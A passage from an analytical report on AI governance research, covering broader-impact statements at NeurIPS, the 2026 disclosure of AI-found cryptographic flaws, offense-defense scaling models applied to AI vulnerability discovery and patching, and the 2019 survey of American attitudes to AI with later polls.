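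Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) then analyzed the rule in *Institutionalizing ethics in AI through broader impact requirements*. They compared it with the ethics boards that review research on human subjects and with the impact sections that some funders require in grant applications. They thought impact statements could help researchers anticipate harm and explain their work to policymakers. But predicting the effects of research is difficult, and researchers had little guidance, limited time and an interest in describing their work favorably. They recommended clearer instructions, better incentives and more openness about how the conference used the statements.

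Studies of the statements found similar problems. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample and found that authors differed in how specific and how certain they were. Common subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference. They drew much the same lessons as the earlier recommendations, that authors needed reasons to take the task seriously and clear expectations about what to write.

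By then NeurIPS had replaced the separate statement with a checklist, used from 2021, that asked authors, among other things, whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. The checklist took less work and made the question part of the paper itself, but it was also easier to answer without much thought.

Neither version could do much about the problem that Shevlane and Dafoe had described. Authors have finished the research by the time they submit a paper, and many have already put it online. A statement at that stage may influence their next project, but it comes too late to affect who first sees the results. Authors also write the statement alone, and they may know nothing about fraud or propaganda. The Malicious Use report had suggested assessing risks before publication in a few sensitive areas, which would have meant more work for authors in those areas and less for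 everyone else.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with findings far more sensitive than GPT-2. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws do not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

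The companies are informing the American government, restricting access to the findings, and keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

Anthropic had been much more open earlier in the year. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better, because experts were still testing the new standards and could learn which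 ones to trust before everyone depended on them.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors largely explain the difference. Publishing an attack on a method that nobody uses yet helps the people choosing a standard and gives criminals nothing to steal. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now. A fix exists, as it does for a browser flaw, but deploying it will take far longer because banks, governments and manufacturers must all replace equipment and software. The fix also will not protect messages already intercepted and stored by an adversary.

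The time gained by secrecy depends on how soon others make the same discoveries. Two companies reached their findings independently within months, which suggests that a third could too. The statement may also help rivals a little, since they now know there is something to find and that it is not in the post-quantum standards. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because organizations will not hurry to replace their systems without being told why.

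According to Faisal (2026), the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December, and the joint statement the next day did not announce a pause.

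Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports withholding details of discoveries that threaten systems in use while experts assess them and prepare defenses, but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less testing would give them less reason to trust it. No one can assume, either, that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for helping to establish the theoretical foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

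The argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If they are years behind, a pause might give defenders useful time, because a spy could steal each new discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries independently, which supports Goldwasser's view, but both are American companies with enormous resources, so this is only weak evidence about anyone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in defense of continuing their work. But Goldwasser also credits open inquiry and independent review for the strength of modern cryptography, and outsiders cannot review findings they are not allowed to see. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely, but did not mention any independent cryptographers. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in 2020 that researchers can share sensitive results within the scientific community without publishing them. Sharing the findings this way would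 let a few outside experts check the claim that there is no immediate threat, but it would somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

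## How attack and defense change with scale

Scholars of war have long studied the offense-defense balance, meaning whether something helps attackers more than defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. For example, two neighboring countries might double their armies, or hackers and software companies might both search twice as hard for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that such changes often don't cancel out. In their two main models, growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

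### A disputed concept

Offense-defense theory holds that war is more likely when attacking is easy, because states then have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first. Scholars have used it to explain arms races, alliances and the outbreak of the First World War. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists critics' standard objections that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, that governments misjudge the balance between offense and defense, and that other causes of war may matter more. Some critics also argued that the balance always favors defense, in which case it explains very little.

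Scholars also disagreed about how to define the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera equated the balance with how feasible conquest is, and included technology, military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy in it. Critics replied that this made his main prediction, that easy conquest makes war more likely, nearly true by definition. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, proposed a narrower measure, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Critics thought this confused the balance with the two sides' power and skill. Lynn-Jones advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance and accept that there are several.

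The idea ran into the same trouble in computer security, where many analysts assumed that attackers have the advantage. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputed this by analyzing the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility. Slayton argued that the balance depends on an operation's value as well as its cost, and on how well each side is organized. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) went further and doubted that it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, since helping defenders is the sensible policy either way.

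Garfinkel and Dafoe avoided part of the dispute by defining a separate balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of actors. If the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, the attacker's expected success is F(A, D). Success might mean territory captured or computers broken into. They then offered two measures, and on both of them a higher number means an easier attack:

- **Ratio-for-success** is D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success.
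- **Success-from-a-ratio** is F(D/R, D), or how well the attacker does when the defender invests R times as much.

Both measures can change as D grows. For example, a wall along a country's whole border protects it far more than twice as well as a wall along half the border, because an attacker can go around the half wall. Germany did roughly this in 1940, when it invaded France through Belgium, where the Maginot Line did not reach. Some older definitions ruled out such changes by assuming a fixed ratio between the attacker's and defender's spending. If that ratio is 3 to 1, an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million would need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million.

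The new definition is precise, but the balance is still hard to measure because nobody knows F for a real conflict. So Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed simple versions of F and worked out how the balance would change.

### Two armies on a border

The first model is of a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its army evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates its army at a few points, but only a limited number of troops can usefully fight in one place. Defenders have the advantage in an even fight.

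With Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustrative values, the border has ten points, each with room for one division per side, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they face. If each side has one division, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of the defender's division. The attacker loses 0.2 of a division, and 0.8 gets through. If each side has k divisions, the attacker fills k points, and k × (1 − k/5) divisions get through. That is 1.2 for two or three divisions per side, 0.8 for four, and none for five.

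As both armies grow, the attacker can at first break through in more places, but eventually the defender has enough troops everywhere to stop it. The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate this. Allied deception made the German army guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies outnumbered it where they came ashore. The Allies were already running short of space on one of the beaches, and if both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible site comfortably. With much smaller armies, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything.

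### Searching for the same flaws

The second model concerns zero days, software flaws unknown to a program's makers and users. Stuxnet used four of them in Windows. Attackers want to find and use these flaws before defenders can find and repair them.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If both sides find ten, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, which leaves nine that the attacker can use. In general, if the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, the attacker gets an average of A × (100 − D)/100 usable flaws, as long as neither A nor D exceeds 100.

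| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, found by the defender too | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 90 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When both sides increase their effort, the attacker gains usable flaws until each side has found half of all the flaws, and then loses them. More effort by the defender alone never hurts the defender, even at low levels. To get one usable flaw, an attacker needs 1.1 units of effort if the defender has put in 10, 2 units if the defender has put in 50, and 10 units if the defender has put in 90. But the defender's effort is then 9, 25 and 9 times the attacker's, so the ratio at which the attacker succeeds also rises and then falls.

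The computer security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders discover, so more searching by both sides would strongly favor attackers. In the model, his conclusion holds when both sides find few flaws, but not when they find most of the flaws that exist.

### Missiles, drones and AI

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the same pattern wherever attackers can exploit gaps in a defense, but the defender can fully protect any single point and could eventually afford to protect them all. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, interceptors work 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get past them hit. Ten missiles would produce one hit on average, and 100 would produce ten. Adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors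 would get in each other's way before they could form a solid wall. Drones can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might provide full protection.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the effects of AI may be easier to predict when it provides more of something familiar than when it creates a new kind of weapon. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. AI tools could greatly increase the number of software flaws that both sides find, which might help attackers at first and defenders later. The short-term effect is less certain in the journal article, because automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders.

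The article left open what a shift toward attackers would mean for peace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which Dafoe later co-wrote, presents a model in which states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because states must arm heavily to deter attack and any wars are large. When the advantage is very large, war is more likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

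### The assumptions in 2026

The prediction that defenders eventually win the search for flaws depends on four main assumptions:

- The stock of flaws is finite, and nobody adds new ones during the search.
- The two sides' discoveries overlap at least as much as chance would produce.
- Defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it.
- Both sides have similar tools, so their efforts grow together.

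The assumption that a program has a finite stock of flaws can hold only for a short time or for a program that seldom changes, because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognized this and predicted a decisive advantage for defenders only if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. There is little sign of that yet. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. Monthly totals should eventually fall if defenders are close to finding every flaw, but one month's total can't show how many remain.

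The evidence on overlapping discoveries is better for defenders. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten fairly cheap models on 95 real flaws AI had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and five other model families found at least 50. If those six had searched independently, they would be expected to miss fewer than one flaw between them. In fact, all ten models missed the same ten flaws, so some flaws are hard for every model, including an attacker's. But luck still matters a great deal, because of the flaws a model found at least once in four identical attempts, it found only 38% in all four. An attacker with the same model as the defender would therefore still find some flaws the defender had missed.

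The assumption that attackers and defenders have similar tools fails badly. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models equal budgets to search the core of Windows for bugs. The best model found 116 distinct bugs and the runner-up 56, while three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each. This gap helps defenders if they get the best models first. Project Glasswing gave selected companies access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and those companies may have had more to gain than most. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), 36% of the flaws published for their products since January 2024 were of the kind that AI most often finds, compared with 20% for 26 other companies outside China.

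Most organizations are not in that position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applied Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to those that are slow to adopt AI defenses. In the 100-flaw example, a defender with 60 units of effort leaves an attacker with 10 units four usable flaws. If the attacker has 60 units and the defender has 10, the attacker gets 54. The same technology can therefore make a large software company safer and a small hospital less safe.

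**Prompt repair** is now the weakest of the four assumptions. Companies have to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on machines that people are using. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) describes a growing backlog, because AI speeds up the discovery of flaws while people still do much of the repair work by hand.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that organizations were racing to repair flaws found by AI and that the repairs could cause new faults. After AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, work to secure it led to some limited outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed that patching for a failure at the National Security Agency on 17 November, when some systems did "not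 come back up". Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also linked patches for AI-discovered flaws to system failures. One security executive told Reuters that emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

Not all of the outages that month can be blamed on AI. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own. The National Security Agency case is the clearest example, and it relies on Clayton's account.

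If the defender can make only a limited number of repairs, its later advantage disappears, and better search tools on both sides keep helping the attacker. Suppose the defender in the 100-flaw example can repair only 30 flaws, however many it finds. With 50 units of effort on each side, the attacker gets 35 usable flaws instead of 25. With 90 it gets 63 instead of nine, and with 100 it gets 70 instead of none. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which new flaws keep arriving and wait in a queue for repair. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

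AI may help with repairs too, but the results so far are mixed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on flaws that were not public, so the models could not have already learned the answers. Models scored better at repair than at attack in two of the five test environments, and worse in three. Even after a repair had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 checks (about 18%), so it would be a mistake to count such flaws as closed, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does.

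*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the main constraint on defenders is moving from finding flaws to sorting them and delivering repairs. Sorting can help a lot because attackers use only a small share of flaws. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Reuters there was evidence that attackers had exploited 1,363 of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed. A company that can tell which flaws attackers are likely to use may be safer after 30 well-chosen repairs than after 70 random ones.

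## The 2019 survey of American attitudes to AI

By 2018 governments and companies were discussing how to regulate AI, but public opinion had played little part. GovAI expected that to change, since voters had influenced American policy on immigration, trade and climate change. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported what 2,000 American adults thought about AI, who should control it, and when machines would outperform people. The survey covered many subjects briefly, and Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

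### How the survey worked

The polling company YouGov ran the survey online from 6 to 14 June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 people from its panel of volunteers and kept 2,000 who together resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers to correct remaining differences, including in how people had voted in the 2016 presidential election. Zhang and Dafoe registered almost all of their analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. They also published the data and code. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, funded the work.

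Zhang and Dafoe reported margins of error for some averages but not for their headline percentages. In a random sample of 2,000, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. If only a third of the sample answers a question, the margin is about 3.8 points. The margins given below for percentages come from the standard formula for random samples and are slightly too narrow, because weighting adds uncertainty. They also cover only random sampling error. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other people, the results will be biased in a way that a larger sample would not correct.

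### Support for developing AI

After reading a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, 41% (±2.2) of respondents supported developing AI and 22% (±1.8) opposed it, while 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. YouGov drew the examples at random from a list of 14, including translation, diagnosing disease and blocking spam. Most of the uses on the list were clearly beneficial and none was a weapon, so the examples may have encouraged support.

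Opinion varied a great deal between groups:

| Group | Support developing AI | Comparison group | Support developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income over $100,000 | 59% (±5.6) | Under $30,000 | 33% (±4.0) |
| Four-year college degree | 57% (±3.9) | High school or less | 29% (±3.3) |
| Computer science or programming experience | 58% (±3.6) | No such experience | 31% (±2.5) |
| Men | 47% (±3.2) | Women | 35% (±2.9) |

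These groups overlap, since programmers are more likely than most people to be well-paid male graduates. Zhang and Dafoe therefore estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Experience with computer science or programming had the largest effect, raising support by 0.30 standard deviations (±0.12). A college degree added 0.18 (±0.12) and being male added 0.17 (±0.10). High income added 0.16, but the margin of error was also 0.16. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that the less enthusiastic groups may hold jobs that are easier to automate. This is plausible, but the survey could not test it.

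### Agreement on "careful management"

The most quoted result is that 82% of Americans agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, while 6% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe copied the statement from a 2017 European Union survey, in which 88% agreed and 7% disagreed. Americans were more likely than Europeans to say they did not know.

A small experiment tested whether the choice of term affected agreement with the statement. Each respondent saw one of three versions. Agreement was 84% for "AI", 82% for "robots", and 81% or 82%, depending on rounding, for the version that used both terms. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

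However, all three versions of the statement expressed the same vague demand, with no mention of a rule, cost or regulator. Someone who wants companies to test their own products and someone who wants the government to ban those products could both agree with it. People answering surveys also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Zhang and Dafoe did not test an opposite statement, such as one saying that AI needs no special rules, which would have shown how much of the 82% agreement came from this tendency.

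Zhang explored the disagreements in a December 2019 policy brief for Brookings, *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of adults trusted the police to use facial recognition, but smaller shares of young people, Black Americans and Democrats did. Among Republicans, 54% thought it very likely that social media platforms censored political views, compared with 20% of Democrats. A slim majority opposed fully autonomous weapons, but research had found that support rose when people heard that other countries were developing them. Zhang concluded that local bans on particular uses were more likely than federal regulation, and that AI researchers might have more influence than the public over weapons policy.

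### Trust in the people who build and manage AI

Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organizations to build AI in the public's best interests, and separately to manage its development and use. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organizations for each task. Scores ranged from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal of confidence).

| Organization | Building AI | Managing AI |
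|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 1.56 ±0.07 | |
| US military | 1.56 ±0.07 | |
| Tech companies in general | 1.44 ±0.07 | 1.33 ±0.07 |
| Non-profit research group, such as OpenAI | 1.44 ±0.07 | |
| International research body, such as CERN | 1.42 ±0.07 | 1.27 ±0.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.40 ±0.08 | 1.24 ±0.07 |
| Google | 1.34 ±0.08 | 1.20 ±0.07 |
| Amazon | 1.33 ±0.07 | 1.24 ±0.07 |
| Apple | 1.29 ±0.07 | 1.20 ±0.07 |
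| National Security Agency | 1.28 ±0.07 | |
| FBI | 1.21 ±0.08 | |
| CIA | 1.21 ±0.07 | |
| NATO | 1.17 ±0.06 | |
| US civilian government | 1.16 ±0.07 | |
| Facebook | 0.85 ±0.07 | 0.91 ±0.07 |
| Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society | | 1.35 ±0.06 |
| Scientific association, such as AAAI | | 1.35 ±0.06 |
| International organizations in general | | 1.10 ±0.06 |
| United Nations | | 1.06 ±0.06 |
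| US federal government | | 1.05 ±0.07 |
| US state governments | | 1.05 ±0.07 |

No organization's average score reached 2, which stood for "a fair amount" of confidence. Facebook came last on both questions. Zhang and Dafoe had found the same low trust in Facebook in a small trial survey in July 2017, before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The scandal broke a few months before the main survey.

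People had more confidence in tech companies than in the federal government to manage AI, but this does not mean they wanted companies to regulate themselves. People can want more regulation while doubting those who would enforce it. Zhang's brief cites another Pew survey in which 51% wanted more regulation of tech companies.

Some names also came with favorable descriptions. Respondents who hovered over the non-profit option could read that OpenAI "seeks to develop safe AI". In March 2019 OpenAI announced it was setting up a company that could pay investors limited profits, so the score in the table is a poor guide to how people would have rated OpenAI even a year later.

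Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper based on the same data, that people who trusted the organizations more were no more likely to support developing AI. Earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, had found that trust and support went together. But Zhang and Dafoe had not planned this analysis in advance, and each person had rated only a few organizations, so the result is only a starting point for further research.

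### Thirteen problems for companies and governments

Each respondent also considered five of 13 problems that AI might cause, and judged how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was to manage. The table follows Zhang and Dafoe's ranking for the United States, which multiplies likelihood by importance. Roughly 750 people judged each problem, so the margins of error are about two points for likelihood and 0.05 for importance.

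| Problem | Likelihood in the US | Likelihood worldwide | Importance (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance that violates civil liberties | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 |
| Fake and harmful online content | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Unsafe self-driving vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 |
| Jobs lost to automation | 62% | 65% | 2.50 |
| AI that acts against human values | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
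| Errors in diagnosing disease | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| US-China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

Respondents considered every problem on the list important, and the importance scores differed so little that the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood. The four highest-ranked problems were all in the news at the time. Importance ratings varied more by age than by problem. Among people over 73, 85% considered each problem very important, compared with 40% of people under 38.

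The item at the bottom described failures that some people feared could kill at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents rated it slightly less important than AI that acts against its users' values, for which the survey's example was physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe inferred that respondents had rated it lower because they thought such a disaster unlikely. But the same people put the chance of the problem affecting many Americans within ten years at 55%. They may instead have rated it low because they skimmed the long description.

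Answers to another question suggest that these probabilities should not be taken literally. Asked about 15 global risks, each serious enough to harm a tenth of the world's population, respondents gave average probabilities that add up to about eight such disasters within ten years. The comparison between risks is more informative. Respondents rated harmful consequences of AI and of synthetic biology the least likely, both at 45%, and natural disasters the most likely, at 69%.

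### Describing an arms race

In the most policy-relevant experiment, all 2,000 people read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. A quarter of them read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages: that America must stay ahead, that the race could lead to war, or that it endangered all of humanity. They then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The percentages agreeing, with margins of about 4.4 points, were:

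| Extra message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| America must stay ahead | 48% | 46% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 50% |
| Danger to humanity | 50% | 51% |

Zhang and Dafoe reported that the message about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share agreeing fell by only three percentage points. The 27% appears to be the relative fall in an average score, from about 0.62 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. In their summary, they describe the change as slight.

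Even that effect may be partly due to chance, because it was the only clear one among six comparisons. The messages about war and about humanity opened with the same paragraph on catastrophic accidents and differed only in what followed. The war message ended with a warning from Elon Musk about a third world war, and the humanity message with a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also hoped AI could be used for good. If the danger of accidents had changed people's minds, both messages should have worked. The nationalist message did not increase support for military spending either, perhaps because people had heard such arguments before.

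Many respondents saw no conflict between arming and cooperating, since their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Later GovAI research studied the rivalry itself.

### What people understood by AI

Other experiments showed how much answers can depend on what people think a word means. Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents a list of ten technologies, all of which used AI or machine learning. They asked which ones used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, with each person seeing only one of those terms. Of the people asked about AI, 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56% picked driverless vehicles, but only 36% picked Google Search and 29% Google Translate. Of those asked about automation, 52% picked Google Search.

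Some of these errors were careless. Only 68% of the people asked about robotics picked industrial robots, and those who took unusually little or unusually long over the survey missed more items. But the errors also reflected a different idea of AI. In a later review, *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) found that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as humanlike. Even someone who used machine learning every day may therefore have been thinking of robots with minds of their own when answering a question about "developing AI".

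In a fourth experiment, respondents said whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. Each group considered a different time frame, which was 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or unspecified. About half of each group disagreed and about a quarter did not know. The time frame made no detectable difference. That is odd if people expected machines to take over more and more work, though they may have thought the economy would eventually adapt.

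### Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence

Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. People with computer science or engineering degrees gave similar figures for the first two dates but only 73% for 2068.

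The 54% figure is partly an artifact of how Zhang and Dafoe processed the answers. Respondents chose from ranges, which Zhang and Dafoe converted to midpoints such as 50% and 70%, so nobody answered 54%. That was the average of the answers, which they assigned to the 13% of respondents who gave none. Among those who answered, the median is in the 40% to 60% range. It is safer to say that Americans thought the odds were about even.

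Respondents were less supportive of high-level machine intelligence than of AI in general. 31% (±2.0) supported developing it and 27% (±1.9) opposed it. More expected it to harm humanity (34%) than to benefit humanity (27%). The 34% includes the 12% (±1.4) of respondents who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The most positive option, "extremely good", came with no example, which may have affected the split between negative and positive answers.

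In the survey, 25% of women supported developing such machines, compared with 39% of men. This is evidence against some commentators' claim that it is mainly men who worry about superhuman AI, at least among the general public.

### What AI researchers expected

Zhang and Dafoe could compare the public with experts because both had worked on a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, led that survey with them and two other colleagues. The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and Dafoe used them for the forecasts in his research agenda.

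Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented papers at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers from Asia expected this in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74.

The dates depended heavily on how the question was asked. Some researchers were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, this should come no later than the first milestone, but their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance only after 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast about tasks. Answers also tended to imply later dates when researchers were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year. This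 inconsistency suggests that they did not have settled views about the future of AI.

Grace and other colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast for machines that beat people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their forecast for machines that could automate every occupation was 2116. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

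The public of 2018 thus seemed to expect advanced AI decades before the experts did. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since beating the median human at almost all tasks is much easier than beating everyone at everything. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained much, writing that their 2017 trial survey had used the experts' definition and still produced early dates. But the definition they printed from that trial requires only the intelligence of an average person, so the trial does not settle the question. The computer scientist Toby Walsh provided better evidence by surveying both groups. In his study, the median expert gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2061, and the median reader of a news article about AI by 2039.

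When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers by the same method as Grace and colleagues, they got a 50% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2026. That year is nearly over and machines still cannot do this, partly because many of the tasks are physical. That alone doesn't make the estimate bad, since it gave only an even chance. The researchers' date of 2061 has held up less well in one respect, because researchers themselves so quickly moved it earlier.

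### The choice of questions

GovAI, which wrote the survey, and Open Philanthropy, which helped fund it, had their own concerns about AI. Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was among those who gave feedback. The questions about an arms race, human extinction and AI that defies human values reflect GovAI's interests. A group worried mainly about policing or working conditions would probably have asked more about those.

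The survey's results show little sign of being skewed toward the answers its authors might have wanted. Respondents put catastrophic failure last on a list of 13 problems that also included privacy, hiring and criminal sentencing, and they placed AI near the bottom of the global risks.

Zhang and Dafoe's views show more clearly in how they interpreted that last result. They contrasted it with "some expert assessment" that unsafe AI could be very dangerous, and saw an opportunity to educate the public. Their two sources for that assessment were an informal survey that FHI had published in 2008 and a larger World Economic Forum survey of nearly 1,000 experts. According to Zhang and Dafoe's footnote, the experts in the larger survey agreed with the public that harm from new technologies, including AI, was less likely and less serious than other risks.

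### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% (±1.8) were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The figures were almost the same a year earlier, at 50%, 10% and 38%.

Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review for Brookings, that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. This was in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when millions of people tried a capable AI system. AI has improved greatly since then, but the share has stayed at about half.

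These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2018, when supporters of AI outnumbered opponents by almost two to one, because someone can support developing a technology and still be more concerned than excited about it. Even surveys from about the same time gave very different impressions. In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult found that 51% supported AI research and 31% opposed it. In a Gallup survey published the next year, 77% expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on life and work, and 23% a negative one. Those two figures add up to 100%, so they include no neutral or unsure answers, both of which were common in the 2018 survey.

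Fear of losing jobs to AI has become more prominent, or at least pollsters now measure it more directly. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state, and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for their thinking. In 2018, job losses ranked only sixth among the 13 problems. YouGov also ran the new survey, in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, so a change of pollster does not explain the difference. But the new survey included 16- and 17-year-olds and asked people what they feared, whereas the 2018 survey asked them to rate the importance of problems. Anthropic also asked about hopes, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three. Anthropic sells AI and had its own reasons for choosing its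 questions, as Zhang and Dafoe had theirs.

Men and women still differ in their views of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has a chapter on the gender gap in both views and use of AI.

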